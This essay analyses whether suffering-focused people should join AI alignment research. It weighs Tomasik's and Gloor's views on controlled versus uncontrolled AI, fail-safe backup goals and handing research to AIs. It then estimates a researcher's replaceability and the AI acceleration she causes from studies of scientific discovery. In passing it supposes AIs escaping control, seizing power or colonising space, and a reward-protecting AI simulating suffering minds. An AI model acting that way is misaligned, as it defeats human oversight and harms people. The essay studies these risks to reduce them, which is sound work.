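Tomasik scores projects out of ten for their value to suffering reducers. He gives ten to finding out whether controlled or uncontrolled AI would cause more suffering, and ten to safety work aimed specifically at reducing suffering. He gives AI control four, partly because it might increase suffering and partly because almost everyone has reason to want it, so it may attract huge investment without suffering reducers.

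He was lukewarm about joining or lobbying the leading AI companies. He saw companies like DeepMind as small parts of a long course of progress and thought it extremely unlikely that any one company's system would take over the world, so he considered it naive to join one in order to shape such a system. He thought influencing people at these companies was valuable, but not vastly more valuable than influencing other powerful people.

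This view depended heavily on his expectation that AI would take many decades. He also wrote that early safety work is most valuable if powerful AI arrives sooner and more abruptly than people expect. AI has advanced much faster than he expected, so by his own reasoning the case for influencing these companies is stronger now, though how much a single employee can influence them is a separate question.

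Overall, he advised working mainly on questions specific to suffering and directing money towards alignment when opportunities arose, while people particularly suited to alignment research could go into it. He followed the advice about money, since *My donations past and present* records that he endorsed donations to MIRI. The Effective Altruism Foundation's *Donation Recommendations 2018* (2018) also suggested MIRI to people who wanted to reduce s-risks, ahead of charities that try to widen humanity's moral concern. In both cases, suffering-focused people supported alignment research, but it was theoretical work with little to offer an AI company's customers, so these examples are less relevant to whether to work on the companies' products.

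### Making failures less bad

Lukas Gloor thinks whether alignment research is good or bad overall may matter less than it seems, and he admits in *Suffering-focused AI safety* (2016) that his research group at first focused too much on this question. AI safety is a broad category, and some parts of it can reduce suffering even if the overall effect is unclear.

Gloor proposes "fail-safe" measures, which would make an AI cause less suffering if humans failed to control it. For example, developers could give an AI a simple backup goal that takes over if its main goal fails certain safety checks. They could also test early systems only on goals that would do comparatively little harm if a system unexpectedly became superintelligent. Gloor thinks avoiding the worst outcomes might be much easier than reaching a utopia, which requires the right people to build the first superintelligence, decide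 which values to give it, work out how to do so and avoid many unforeseen errors.

Gloor also wanted safety researchers to focus on the kinds of AI whose failures would cause the most suffering. An AI designed to make as many paperclips as possible has a reason not to use resources on anything else. One whose only goal is to protect a single paperclip, or its own reward signal, could achieve that with few resources and use whole galaxies for precautionary research, including simulations of suffering minds. He thought reinforcement learning might lead to the second kind of AI, which made it a promising target for safety work.

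Tomasik, who supplied the central idea for Gloor's paper, sees a difficulty with some of these measures, because anyone who can stop an uncontrolled AI from colonising space could probably have controlled it in the first place. Backup goals partly avoid this difficulty because they are meant mainly for near misses, where the developers already care about safety and may agree to add a backup goal. Someone still has to persuade them, which is easier for a person who works with them. Gloor's proposal therefore gives suffering-focused people a reason to join the alignment field, or at least to stay close to it.

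Gloor adds that such work must not speed up AI, either in general or in the approaches that are hardest to control. His own example, reinforcement learning, shows how hard this is, because safety work there includes RLHF, the best-known case of capabilities spillover. A backup goal is much less useful to customers than RLHF.

### If alignment will succeed anyway

Tobias Baumann, whose main interest is reducing s-risks, suggests in *Why I expect successful (narrow) alignment* (2018) that suffering reducers should assume the alignment problem will be solved. By "narrow" alignment he means that AI systems behave broadly as their operators intend, even if those intentions are bad. He put the probability of this at about 90%, or about 80% after taking other people's views into account.

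One of his reasons is that AI may develop gradually and across many separate systems, which would let developers fix problems as they arise. He also expects large investments in alignment once the problem becomes apparent, because a powerful system that doesn't reliably do what its owner wants isn't economically useful. His last reason is that only one of many approaches needs to work. He concludes that suffering reducers should work on the s-risks that would remain, for instance through moral advocacy or safety measures against the worst cases. He notes that this assumes aligned AI isn't vastly harder to influence than misaligned AI.

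Baumann's forecast doesn't imply that extra alignment work changes little. He doesn't claim this either, and he says that his post isn't a critique of alignment work. An 80% chance of success leaves a 20% chance of failure, and his forecast depends on many more people working on alignment. If they all stayed away because of the forecast, it would probably turn out wrong. Late investment may also be less useful than he expects if Soares is right that alignment depends on serial work, because extra money later can't make up for lost years.

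Some alignment researchers have since become similarly optimistic. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his job in AI safety because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British research agency, cut his estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. Others disagree, including Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic. He is pleased with the alignment of current models but very worried about future ones. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he expects developers to cope if they only have to train away easily detected faults, but he thinks the problem may well be harder.

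Baumann's optimism also weakens one reason for abstaining. A researcher who thinks controlled AI would cause more suffering can't prevent it by staying away if companies will align their AI anyway.

### Research that AIs could do later

Some people dismiss s-risk research because they expect AIs to take it over. If alignment succeeds, they say, aligned AIs can do the research, and if it fails, there is little hope of influencing the future anyway. In *Claims about counterfactual value of interventions given AI assistance should be consistent*, Anthony DiGiovanni replies that anyone who reasons this way should also discount alignment research. His argument goes roughly as follows:

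1. If AIs that pose little risk of taking over will be able to do some piece of research in time, it has less counterfactual value for humans to do it now.
2. AI companies will align models on tasks that humans can check, because this makes the models useful.
3. Such models can help to align AIs on tasks that humans can't check, while posing little risk of taking over.
4. AIs will therefore be able to do much of alignment research in time, arguably including the hardest parts.
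5. So it has less counterfactual value for humans to do that alignment research now.

People who dismiss s-risk research on these grounds already rely on the first premise. DiGiovanni describes the second and third premises as plausible and apparently fairly common among alignment researchers. He points out that handing alignment work to AIs was the main plan of OpenAI's alignment team and part of Anthropic's.

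Humans still have reasons to do some of this work. They need practice to recognise good alignment research and to provide examples for training AIs. Doing the work also helps them learn how hard the problem is, and so whether to push against deploying certain AIs. If each generation of AIs helps to align the next, the first one needs good human input. DiGiovanni thinks all of this applies to s-risk research as well. For example, whether AIs end up in destructive conflicts may depend on their early beliefs and how they make decisions, so aligning their values may not be enough.

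The third premise now looks like the weakest. DiGiovanni had in mind models that only make predictions, but today's AI systems increasingly carry out long series of actions. If the AIs doing alignment research are agents, people will have to make them fairly trustworthy before relying on them. Humans therefore have to do more of the alignment work first, and the discount on that part should be smaller.

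The two kinds of research may also have different deadlines. Suppose AIs that can be trusted to do research arrive in 2029 and AIs capable of seizing power arrive in 2030. The research AIs would have one year to finish the alignment work, but if the first decisions that could lead to an s-risk come in 2040, they would have eleven years for s-risk research. However, if training before 2030 settles how AIs will behave in conflicts, much of the s-risk research has the same deadline as alignment. DiGiovanni agrees that alignment work is probably more likely to affect the chance of misalignment than s-risk work is to affect the chance of an s-risk, but he thinks people exaggerate the difference.

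His conclusion is about consistency, so one can accept it and lower one's estimate of both kinds of research. One commenter replied that they already discount alignment for this reason. The same discount should apply to capabilities spillover. If AIs would discover a training method in 18 months, a human who discovers it today brings it forward by at most 18 months, whether the method makes AI safer or more profitable.

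### The best case for each choice

The strongest case for abstaining to avoid speeding up AI assumes that AI arriving earlier would mean more suffering, even after allowing for hardware overhangs and less careful rivals. It also requires a researcher whose work spills over a lot into AI capabilities and whom nobody would soon replace, such as an unusually inventive person developing training methods at a leading company. The good she does there, including any influence on how AI arrives, must also be worth less than the time lost by making it arrive sooner.

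The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Should Suffering-Reducers Focus on AI?* gives some support to the last of these premises. It mentions doubts that a small group of altruists can do much to steer a technology driven by deep economic and strategic pressures, and the risk that better alignment makes misuse easier. But if those pressures limit a small group's influence over AI that much, the group probably also has little effect on how soon AI arrives.

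Someone who thinks human-controlled AI would cause more suffering than uncontrolled AI can argue for abstaining from alignment work regardless of when AI arrives. This argument still requires that others wouldn't do her work in her place, because otherwise humans would be just as likely to stay in control. She would also need to be much surer than Tomasik is that human control makes things worse.

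High replaceability therefore weakens both cases. It can still be a reason for a suffering-focused person to do something else, if her work elsewhere would be harder to replace. Tomasik guessed that several times as many brilliant altruists were working on AI safety as on reducing suffering in the far future. *The case for suffering-focused AI governance* describes one alternative, examining policies that people already propose for reasons such as national security or cyberattacks and modifying them to also reduce suffering. Being harder to replace elsewhere seems to me a better reason for most suffering-focused people to stay out of alignment research than the harm they would do by joining.

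The best case for joining applies if others would do a researcher's technical work about as soon without her. She then hardly affects when advanced AI arrives, so she doesn't need to know whether an earlier arrival is better or worse. But the people who would replace her probably don't share her priorities, and might never propose a backup goal or ask whether a near miss would cause more suffering than a complete failure. Tomasik adds that many value systems support alignment research, so joining is also a way to cooperate with them.

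This works only if the job leaves her some freedom. If her employer chooses all her projects, her values may make no difference to the research. If she chooses them herself, she will probably do work that nobody else would have done soon, so any spillover from it is largely due to her. Gloor's backup goals suit her better than a new training method, because few others would work on them and they have little commercial use. If she instead develops a training method that nobody else would have developed for years, she can no longer ignore her effect on when AI arrives. She then has to believe either that an earlier arrival does little harm or that her influence on how AI arrives outweighs the time lost.

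## How often other scientists would have made the same discovery

Nobody can observe how soon someone else would have developed a particular AI training method, but sociologists and economists have studied similar questions in other sciences, where more time has passed and the records are better. Some counted discoveries that several people made independently. Others looked at what happened to a field when scientists suddenly left or joined it for reasons unrelated to the research.

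### Counting duplicates

Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently at about the same time. They found these cases, which date from 1420 to 1901, in scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks, according to *Progression of the Inevitable*. Five people were each supposed to be the sole inventor of the steamboat. Ogburn and Thomas concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place, and that it doesn't depend on any single inventor. Most of the duplicates fell within the same decade, as Writing for Your Life's *A collection of existing parts* notes. A decade is short by historical standards, but a researcher who brought powerful AI forward by that much would have had an enormous effect.

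The sociologist Robert Merton collected 264 cases of multiple discovery in 1961, by Stein's count. The University of Turku's *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes his claim that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples". On this view, the discoveries that need a special explanation are those made only once. One of Merton's examples was Henry Cavendish, who left many discoveries unpublished that other people later made again. The example supports Merton's claim that someone else would eventually make the same discovery, but this could take decades. Cavendish found the relation between voltage and current, now called Ohm's law, in 1781, and Georg Ohm published it in 1827.

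A list of known duplicates shows that independent discovery is possible but, as Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?*, not how common it is, because nobody compiled a matching list of discoveries without duplicates. Counting duplicates can also underestimate how often others would have made the same discovery, because once a result is public, people who would have found it themselves usually hear of it and work on something else.

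In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (Merton, 1963), Merton pointed out another gap in the evidence. Historians know who solved a problem but usually not how many others tried and failed, so they can't tell how many scientists have to work on a problem before someone is likely to solve it within a given time. He warned that if funders cut the grants for a problem to one or two, the discovery might no longer be inevitable, at least for a while.

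He also thought that others would eventually make every discovery a genius had made, but that it would take a considerable number of them to do it. If so, a scientist can be very hard to replace even when someone else would eventually have made each of her discoveries.

### From duplicates to delays

Clancy reviews several estimates of how often researchers duplicate each other's discoveries. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 63% said someone had beaten them to a result at least once in their careers, but only 1.2% said this had happened with their current project. If the average project was half finished, the risk was about 2.5% per project. In evolutionary medicine, 5.6% of the new technical terms that caught on appeared in more than one paper in their first year, though some of those papers probably shared an author. The US patent office had about two formal disputes over who invented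 something first for every 10,000 successful applications.

In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) analyze more than 40 million journal articles and reach a conclusion closer to Merton's. They look for papers that independently displaced the same earlier work, so that later researchers cited the new papers instead of the old one, and find that breakthroughs tend to come in such groups. The test is loose, because two quite different results can make the same old paper obsolete. They also find that the number of duplicates varies more than Merton's model predicted, with a long tail of discoveries that many people made.

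Clancy's figures can be turned into delays. Suppose that in any year there is a chance *h* that someone else makes a certain discovery. The chance that nobody has made it after *n* years is

(1 − *h*)ⁿ,

and the average wait is 1/*h* years. If *h* is 2–3%, the chance that nobody has made the discovery after 20 years is 54–67%. If *h* is 10%, it falls to 12%, but the average wait is still ten years. Someone can therefore be right that a discovery was nearly certain to happen without her and still have brought it forward by a decade.

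The average doesn't show how widely ideas differ. Suppose a tenth of ideas are obviously important and have a 20% chance of rediscovery each year, while the rest have a 0.5% chance. The average is 2.45%, in line with the surveys. After 20 years, someone will have rediscovered about 99% of the important ideas but fewer than 10% of the others.

Real research seems to work somewhat like this. In structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, the most popular group of similar proteins attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical one. Stein (2021) found that the structures with the most scientific potential drew more competitors, and that teams finished them faster but did lower-quality work. Clancy concludes that ideas are least likely to have a second discoverer when their importance becomes clear only afterwards. Chain-of-thought prompting,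 which stayed within a small circle of people around a text adventure game for years, seems to have been one of these ideas.

### When two teams finish together

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, studied teams that lost a race to publish. They also chose structural biology, because a protein has one correct structure and it is easy to tell when two teams have done the same work. Journals require researchers to deposit each structure in a central database, which keeps it secret until publication. Hill and Stein counted a race whenever a second team deposited its version before the first team's became public, so the second team had finished without seeing its rival's structure. Of 67,297 projects between 1999 and 2017, about 5% were in such a race, and roughly half of those lost.

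In one race, a team at the University of California, Irvine, deposited the structure of a protein complex on 27 March 2013, a week before a team at Leiden University deposited a nearly identical one. Irvine's structure became public on 19 June and Leiden's on 21 August, so without the Irvine team, other biologists would probably have waited two more months to see the structure. Irvine's paper appeared in *Science* and received 52 citations in five years, against 39 for Leiden's paper in a less prominent journal. Across all the races, losing papers received 21% fewer citations. Citations reflect how scientists share out credit, but the two-month delay is a much better guide to how much difference the Irvine team made.

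Hill and Stein also asked 822 structural biologists how likely they were to lose such a race after submitting a paper but before publishing it. They guessed 27% on average, but the real figure was about 3%. These scientists were worried about their careers, whereas an alignment researcher may find it comforting to think a rival is close behind. But if she overestimates the competition as much as they did, she will greatly overestimate her replaceability.

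The 5% leaves out rivals who were a year from finishing, so other teams would soon have discovered more than 5% of the structures anyway. Hill and Stein looked separately at teams that had collected their data but not yet deposited a structure when a rival published. These teams took 1.4 years longer to deposit than teams that lost later in the process, and they tended to add more structures and more analysis of what the protein does. The winner therefore changed both when the first structure appeared and what the losing team worked on.

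### When a leading scientist dies

A more direct way to study replaceability is to look at what happens after a scientist dies unexpectedly. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) compared 5,267 collaborators of 112 eminent life scientists who had died unexpectedly with similar collaborators of eminent scientists who had lived. After a scientist died, their collaborators' output, adjusted for journal quality, fell by 5–8% and didn't recover. Each scientist who died had 47 of these collaborators on average, so the total loss per death was about the normal output of two to four collaborators.

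Collaborators whose research topics were closest to the star's lost 12.2%. Having worked in the same place as the star made no clear difference, nor did the star's connections to grant committees. Azoulay and colleagues infer that the collaborators had mainly lost a source of ideas, though they can't rule out every other explanation, such as the star's influence over journal editors.

People other than a scientist's collaborators might also continue the work. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin therefore compared whole subfields after the deaths of 452 star scientists with matched subfields. Former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield, while everyone else published 8.6% more. Five years after the death, the extra papers fully made up for the missing ones.

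Most of the growth in papers came from scientists who had not been active in the subfield before. Their papers covered its mainstream topics but drew on newer and different literature, mostly didn't build on the star's work, and were disproportionately likely to be highly cited. These scientists had apparently stayed away because they were reluctant to challenge a famous scientist. A star may therefore speed up her collaborators but slow down other people, and her effect on the whole subfield could be small or even negative.

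The study counts papers, and the replacements worked differently, so the five-year figure doesn't estimate how much later any particular discovery came. The researchers also warn against applying their results to fields with a different structure, such as particle physics, where the equipment is so expensive that a few huge teams dominate. Developing the largest AI models is similar to particle physics in this respect.

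### When mathematicians arrive

The collapse of the Soviet Union instead added researchers to a field. NBER's *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012), which summarizes work by the economists George Borjas and Kirk Doran, reports that over 1,000 Soviet mathematicians emigrated and about 30% of them settled in the United States. Because Soviet mathematicians had been strong in some areas and weak in others, Borjas and Doran could compare Americans who worked in the Soviet specialities with Americans who didn't, before and after 1992.

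Borjas and Doran estimated that an American whose research interests fully matched the Soviet pattern published 0.13 fewer papers a year than one whose interests were unrelated to it. Over 17 years, that is about 2.2 fewer papers, when the average American published 6.8 in the same period. The Americans with the most overlap also wrote about a fifth fewer papers in the top 5% by citations. In *Cognitive Mobility*, Borjas and Doran found that Americans moved away from the areas that had received many émigrés.

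The most likely explanation is that university posts and funding didn't grow to match the number of mathematicians, so the newcomers displaced others. When someone turns down a job in a field like that, someone else takes it, and total output hardly changes. AI companies have been adding jobs quickly, so an extra researcher probably displaces fewer people. But researchers at these companies still compete for computing power, and a newcomer's experiments may use chips that a colleague would otherwise have used.

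Before 1990, mathematicians on the two sides of the Iron Curtain had limited access to each other's work, which makes the period useful evidence about delay. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America he thought might know how to solve it. He then asked a Soviet mathematician and learned that the Soviets had done a lot of work on such problems. This is only one anecdote, and Clancy notes that it's unclear whether Soviet ideas greatly improved mathematics elsewhere once they could flow freely. But it shows that a large community of capable people can fail to find something for decades after others have found it.

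### How fast rivals copy a method in AI

The best-known case in AI suggests a much shorter delay. On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a language model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI had trained it with reinforcement learning, rewarding chains of reasoning that led to good answers. The company announced that the model improved with more of this training and with more time to think, but it hid the model's full reasoning and didn't publish the details of its training method.

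The Chinese company DeepSeek released a preview of a similar model on 20 November, 69 days after the preview of o1. On 20 January 2025, 130 days after the o1 preview, it released the finished model, R1, with downloadable weights and a paper explaining how DeepSeek had trained it. DeepSeek reported that R1 performed about as well as o1 on tests of mathematics and programming.

These 130 days are the time it took to copy a method already known to work. OpenAI had told its rivals that reinforcement learning on long chains of reasoning worked, which is often what takes the most resources to find out. Without that announcement, DeepSeek might have taken longer or used its chips for something else. OpenAI had also been working on the method for some time before releasing anything. In November 2023, Reuters reported on an OpenAI project called Q\*, which later press reports linked to o1. Counting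 from that report, the interval is 14 months.

In February 2024, seven months before o1, DeepSeek had already published the reinforcement learning algorithm it later used for R1, in a paper on mathematical reasoning. Another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, presented a reasoning model in the same week as R1. Several groups were therefore close to the method, and some would probably have found it without OpenAI, perhaps within a year or so.

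If the average wait were 130 days, a rival would have roughly a 23% chance of success in any given month, compared with 2–3% in a year for Clancy's typical project. But o1 and R1 are famous partly because the gap between them was so short, so treating them as typical repeats the mistake of counting only known duplicates. They better illustrate what happens when a method is obviously valuable and many well-funded teams want it.

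Even 130 days is probably too high an estimate for an individual. If one member of the o1 team had never joined OpenAI, her colleagues would have been the first to do her work instead, and they already had the code, the chips and the plan. She might have sped up the work by only a few days or weeks, unless the central idea was hers and nobody around her would have tried it.

### AI systems as the replacement

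The replacement could also be an AI system. These systems are quickly getting better at AI research work, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), a report by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. How much this shortens a researcher's head start depends on whether the replacement has to copy a method or invent one.

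Copying a discovery is easier than making it. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from AI as Normal Technology, notes that many evaluations over the past year found that AI agents can make progress on research tasks where success is easy to check. Reproducing a published method is largely a task of this kind, because the method already describes what to build and a test shows whether it works.

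Inventing a method is more open-ended. AI as Normal Technology concludes, from early evidence in two case studies, that agents can't yet do open-ended research. This may soon change if their abilities keep improving rapidly.

It also helps to consider research tasks separately, because the same researcher might be easy to replace at debugging a training run but hard to replace at deciding which run is worth doing. Epoch AI has listed more than sixty tasks in AI research and development and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far current systems automate it. Import AI, a newsletter on AI research, argues that even if AI systems improve only at engineering, some firms will become much faster.

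Suppose without a certain researcher, a rival would take ten months to think of her method and another four to build it. If AI systems cut the building time to one month, her head start only falls from 14 months to 11, because most of it came from having the idea first. If AI systems can also come up with the idea, her head start may nearly disappear, though that would still depend on whether anyone used scarce chips to look for it.

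### Applying this to alignment research

Many teams race to do some kinds of alignment research, but other kinds might not be rediscovered for decades. A technique that makes a model better at following instructions is more like o1's training method, because companies can see its value in advance. Someone else would probably develop it within months. People disagree about whether this was already true of RLHF when alignment researchers first worked on it. A backup goal that limits suffering if the main goal fails is closer to an ordinary scientific paper. Few people are looking for it, and at Clancy's rates it could easily go 20 years without being rediscovered.

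This supports Christiano's view that early alignment work can speed up alignment by much more than it speeds up capabilities. If rivals would have found the profitable part of a researcher's work four months later, and nobody would have done the rest for five years, she has brought the safety benefit forward by fifteen times as much as the profitable part. The argument fails for ideas that turn out to be unexpectedly profitable. Few others would have discovered them, so their inventor may bring AI forward by more than she thinks, and she can't easily recognise such ideas beforehand.

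The size of the field matters too. Merton's warning about cutting the number of grants applies to any alignment problem that only two or three people are working on, because losing one of them might delay a solution by years. The studies of star scientists suggest that if the leader of a popular research agenda left, others might soon publish as many papers as before, but on their own ideas.

AI systems could shorten all these delays, though probably not equally. A company can check whether a training method raises a test score, so AI systems can search for such methods by trial and error. It is much harder to check whether a model would behave well in an untested situation, or whether a proposed safeguard would prevent suffering. As long as AI systems remain better at tasks with checkable answers, they will replace a researcher's contribution to capabilities sooner than much of her contribution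 to safety.

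## Converting a year of research into days of acceleration

A researcher's marginal acceleration of AI depends on how soon someone else would have made the same discoveries, how much of the field's progress the researcher accounts for, and how much faster a field moves when more people work in it. A short formula combines these factors. Its inputs are very uncertain, but working through them shows which ones matter and roughly how large the acceleration can get.

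### Building the formula

In a field of *N* researchers, one more researcher raises research labour by a fraction 1/*N*. The elasticity *e* is the percentage by which the rate of progress rises when research labour rises by one per cent, so she speeds up the field by about *e*/*N*. If she works for a year, the field ends the year ahead by *e*/*N* of a year, or 365 × *e*/*N* days.

As an illustration, let *N* be 3,000 and *e* be 0.4. The field then gains 0.049 days, or about 70 minutes. That is the figure for an average capabilities researcher whom nobody would have replaced. For an alignment researcher there are two further discounts. Her capabilities spillover may be only a fraction *f* of what an average capabilities researcher contributes, and others would have done a share *r* of her work anyway:

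days gained per researcher-year = 365 × *e* × (1/*N*) × *f* × (1 − *r*)

If *f* is 0.1 and *r* is 0.5, the 70 minutes fall to about 3.5 minutes.

Replacement is easy to count twice here. The elasticity *e* is below 1 partly because researchers duplicate each other's work, so it already accounts for what her existing colleagues would have covered. *r* should include only people who would newly take up her work.

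The formula also works only for small changes. If half of the 3,000 researchers stopped for a year, the field would run at 0.5^0.4, or 76%, of its normal speed and lose 88 days, whereas adding up the formula's loss for each of the 1,500 researchers gives 73 days. If everyone stopped, the field would lose the whole year, but the formula gives 146 days.

### The number of researchers

Nobody publishes *N*. Informal guesses range from hundreds to low thousands of person-years of frontier AI research per year. Published headcounts don't give *N* either, because they mix researchers with sales and operations staff. *N* also depends on whether one counts everyone in machine learning or only the people who bring the milestone closer, as in Christiano's headcount argument. The 70 minutes become three and a half hours if *N* is 1,000, and 21 minutes if *N* is 10,000.

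The number is also growing fast. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) collects estimates that total staff at the leading AI companies doubled or tripled each year from 2023 to 2025. If *N* doubles every year, a researcher's second year counts half as much as her first, her third a quarter as much, and so on. Her whole career, however long, then adds up to less than twice her first year, or under seven minutes in the illustration. Growth can't stay that fast for a whole career, but while it does, the formula gives more weight to early work.

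### How much faster more people make a field

Economists usually study the elasticity with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

(1/*A*) × d*A*/d*t* = *θ* × *A*^(−*β*) × *I*^*λ*

*A* is the level of technology. For AI software it could be efficiency, meaning how little computing power a system needs to reach a given standard. The left side is the rate at which *A* grows. *I* is research input, and *θ* is a constant. *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out, and *λ* measures crowding. Doubling the growth rate takes twice the research input if *λ* is 1, and four times if it is 0.5.

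The illustrative value of 0.4 has less support than its closeness to a published estimate suggests. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) fitted the equation to eleven years of improvements in Stockfish, an open-source chess program, and found a *λ* of 0.39, with a standard error of 0.08. Its measure of input was the number of tests that Stockfish's developers ran each day, which is closer to computing power than to people.

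For four other kinds of software, they did count people, using those who had written papers on the subject. Their central estimates of *λ* ran from about 1.3 for linear programming to 2.1 for programs that solve logic puzzles, which would mean that researchers help each other more than they get in each other's way. However, each field had only a single figure for its overall rate of progress, and the ranges are very wide. For computer vision, the 90% interval runs from 0.29 to 6.

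More data doesn't necessarily help. Erdil and colleagues had 66 years of changes in the productivity of the whole US economy, but the number of researchers and productivity had risen almost in step. They reckon this leaves about as much information for telling *λ* and *β* apart as three independent data points would. They couldn't rule out a *λ* of zero, which would mean that their measure of research had no effect on productivity at all. That is hard to believe, and probably reflects the limits of the measure more than the effect of research.

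*Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) collects earlier studies of whole economies, which put the elasticity between 0.1 and 0.85. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses 0.4 for software research in one calculation and 0.14 in another, with research input measured in dollars. So 0.4 is a reasonable guess for some kind of research input, but none of these studies measures how AI progress responds to the number of AI researchers.

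Cunningham and colleagues describe a way round this that uses what companies spend money on. A company that spends efficiently should get as much research from its last dollar on staff as from its last dollar on chips. So if a third of the research budget goes on staff, one per cent more staff yields about a third of a per cent more research effort. A 2024 estimate put researchers' pay at about a third of the cost of training AI models. For American research in general, labour makes up around 70% of spending, and Forethought uses 0.7 as the corresponding elasticity. Applying that figure to AI probably overstates the importance of people, since AI research uses an unusually large amount of hardware.

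A third is still too high for *e*. It leaves out crowding, which means multiplying by *λ*, and it covers only software progress, while AI also improves through larger training runs. Davidson's *Speed-up calculator* assumes that software accounts for half of AI progress. Multiplying a third by a half, and by a *λ* between 0.4 and 1, gives an *e* between 0.07 and 0.17.

This method depends on companies knowing what their researchers are worth. If they don't, their budgets only reflect what they believe. The figure may also be out of date. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement that the share of its research computing power going to internal AI coding grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026. As companies spend more of their research budgets on AI labour, the share that depends on any human shrinks.

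### When chips are the bottleneck

AI researchers have given estimates that can be compared with these. For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), interviewers asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies to imagine that each person at their company had 30 digital copies, all thinking 30 times as fast as a human, while the supply of chips for experiments kept growing as before. The researchers thought that with 900 times the labour, AI progress might be 2 to 20 times as fast.

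Dividing the logarithm of the speed-up by the logarithm of the extra labour turns this into an elasticity. For a doubling of speed, the elasticity is ln 2/ln 900, or 0.10, and for a twentyfold speed-up it is 0.44. Most of the five said the main constraint would be the time and computing power needed to run experiments. One said there was already a backlog of experiments.

These are guesses by five people the interviewers found through their own contacts, and the scenario is very different from hiring one more person. If chips are scarce, the first extra researcher should help more than the last of 900, so the elasticity at today's staffing may be higher than the average over the whole increase. But part of the extra labour in the scenario came from faster thinking, which doesn't cause the crowding that extra people do.

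Whether researchers can make up for a shortage of chips is disputed. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek split their spending between chips and staff from 2014 to 2024, as computing power became much cheaper relative to salaries. They estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which means that chips and researchers replace each other easily. The elasticity measures how strongly companies shift towards chips when staff become relatively more expensive.

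Whitfill and Wu then assumed instead that researchers need experiments close to the size of the best current models. Those experiments have become more expensive because the models have grown faster than chips have become cheaper. Under this assumption, the same data gave an estimate of about zero, which would mean that researchers and experiments are useless without each other. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, some of them rough guesses, and they don't claim to know which assumption is right.

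Under either version, the share of its budget that a company spends on staff gives the effect of a small change in staff, such as one researcher joining or leaving. This holds as long as the company balances its spending between staff and computing power and can substitute one for the other to some extent. The two versions give different results when labour grows much faster than computing power, as it would if AI systems took over the research.

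One of Forethought's interviewees said that fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model, uses little computing power and is limited more by talent. RLHF is a form of fine-tuning, so an alignment researcher who works on such methods may be in a part of the field where people matter more than they do on average.

The other consequence is that *f* can be negative. Suppose a company has a fixed stock of chips, and chips account for two thirds of its research costs and staff for one third. Losing one per cent of its chips would then slow its research twice as much as losing one per cent of its staff. If an alignment researcher with a spillover of 0.1 used chips that her colleagues would otherwise have used to advance capabilities, she would cancel her own speedup by using a twentieth as many as the average capabilities researcher, and slow AI down by using more. This doesn't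 apply to a company that can easily buy more chips, or to one that sets aside a fixed amount for safety research whoever it employs.

The remaining inputs have even less evidence behind them. An *f* of 0.1 means that ten alignment researchers speed AI up as much as one capabilities researcher, and nobody has measured this. An *r* of 0.5 happens to match Todd's guess about ordinary labour markets. The following combinations show roughly how much the result can vary.

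| | *N* | *e* | *f* | *r* | Gain per researcher-year |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Alignment researcher (illustrative) | 3,000 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 3.5 minutes |
| Capabilities researcher, no replacement | 3,000 | 0.4 | 1 | 0 | 70 minutes |
| Large field limited by chips | 10,000 | 0.07 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 11 seconds |
| Small field limited by people | 1,000 | 0.44 | 1 | 0 | 3.9 hours |

Even the highest of these figures is well under a day, but they are all for average researchers. They also measure the head start at the time of the work, when the milestone may still be years away.

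### What happens to a head start

The number of days saved is the extra progress from the original work that remains when the milestone arrives, divided by the field's daily progress at that time.

In Jones's equation, reaching a given level of technology takes a certain total of research effort, added up over the years and adjusted for crowding. A year of someone's ordinary research now adds a fixed amount to that total, and a bigger field will later add the same amount in less time. If the number of researchers triples every year and *e* is 0.4, the field's daily contribution grows by a factor of 3^0.4, or 1.55, each year. The 70 minutes then shrink to 45 minutes if the milestone is a year away and to 19 minutes if it is three years away.

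A discovery that raises the field's efficiency by some percentage keeps its full value if growth is steady, as the DeepMind commenter's reply to Conjecture implied. This requires that ideas don't get harder to find. If they do, a field without the discovery partly catches up, because it has easier ideas left to find than a field that has used the discovery.

Some work speeds up all later progress. If it makes progress faster by a fraction *h*, a milestone *T* days away arrives about *h* × *T* days sooner. For example, if *e* is 0.4, a programming tool that makes every frontier researcher 0.1% more productive speeds up progress by 0.04%. That saves seven hours if the milestone is two years away and a day and a half if it is ten years away. But if someone else would have built an equally good tool after a year, the tool saves only three and a half hours, however distant the milestone is. The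 time saved could also grow in this way for work that attracts lasting investment, but only for as long as the investors would otherwise have stayed out.

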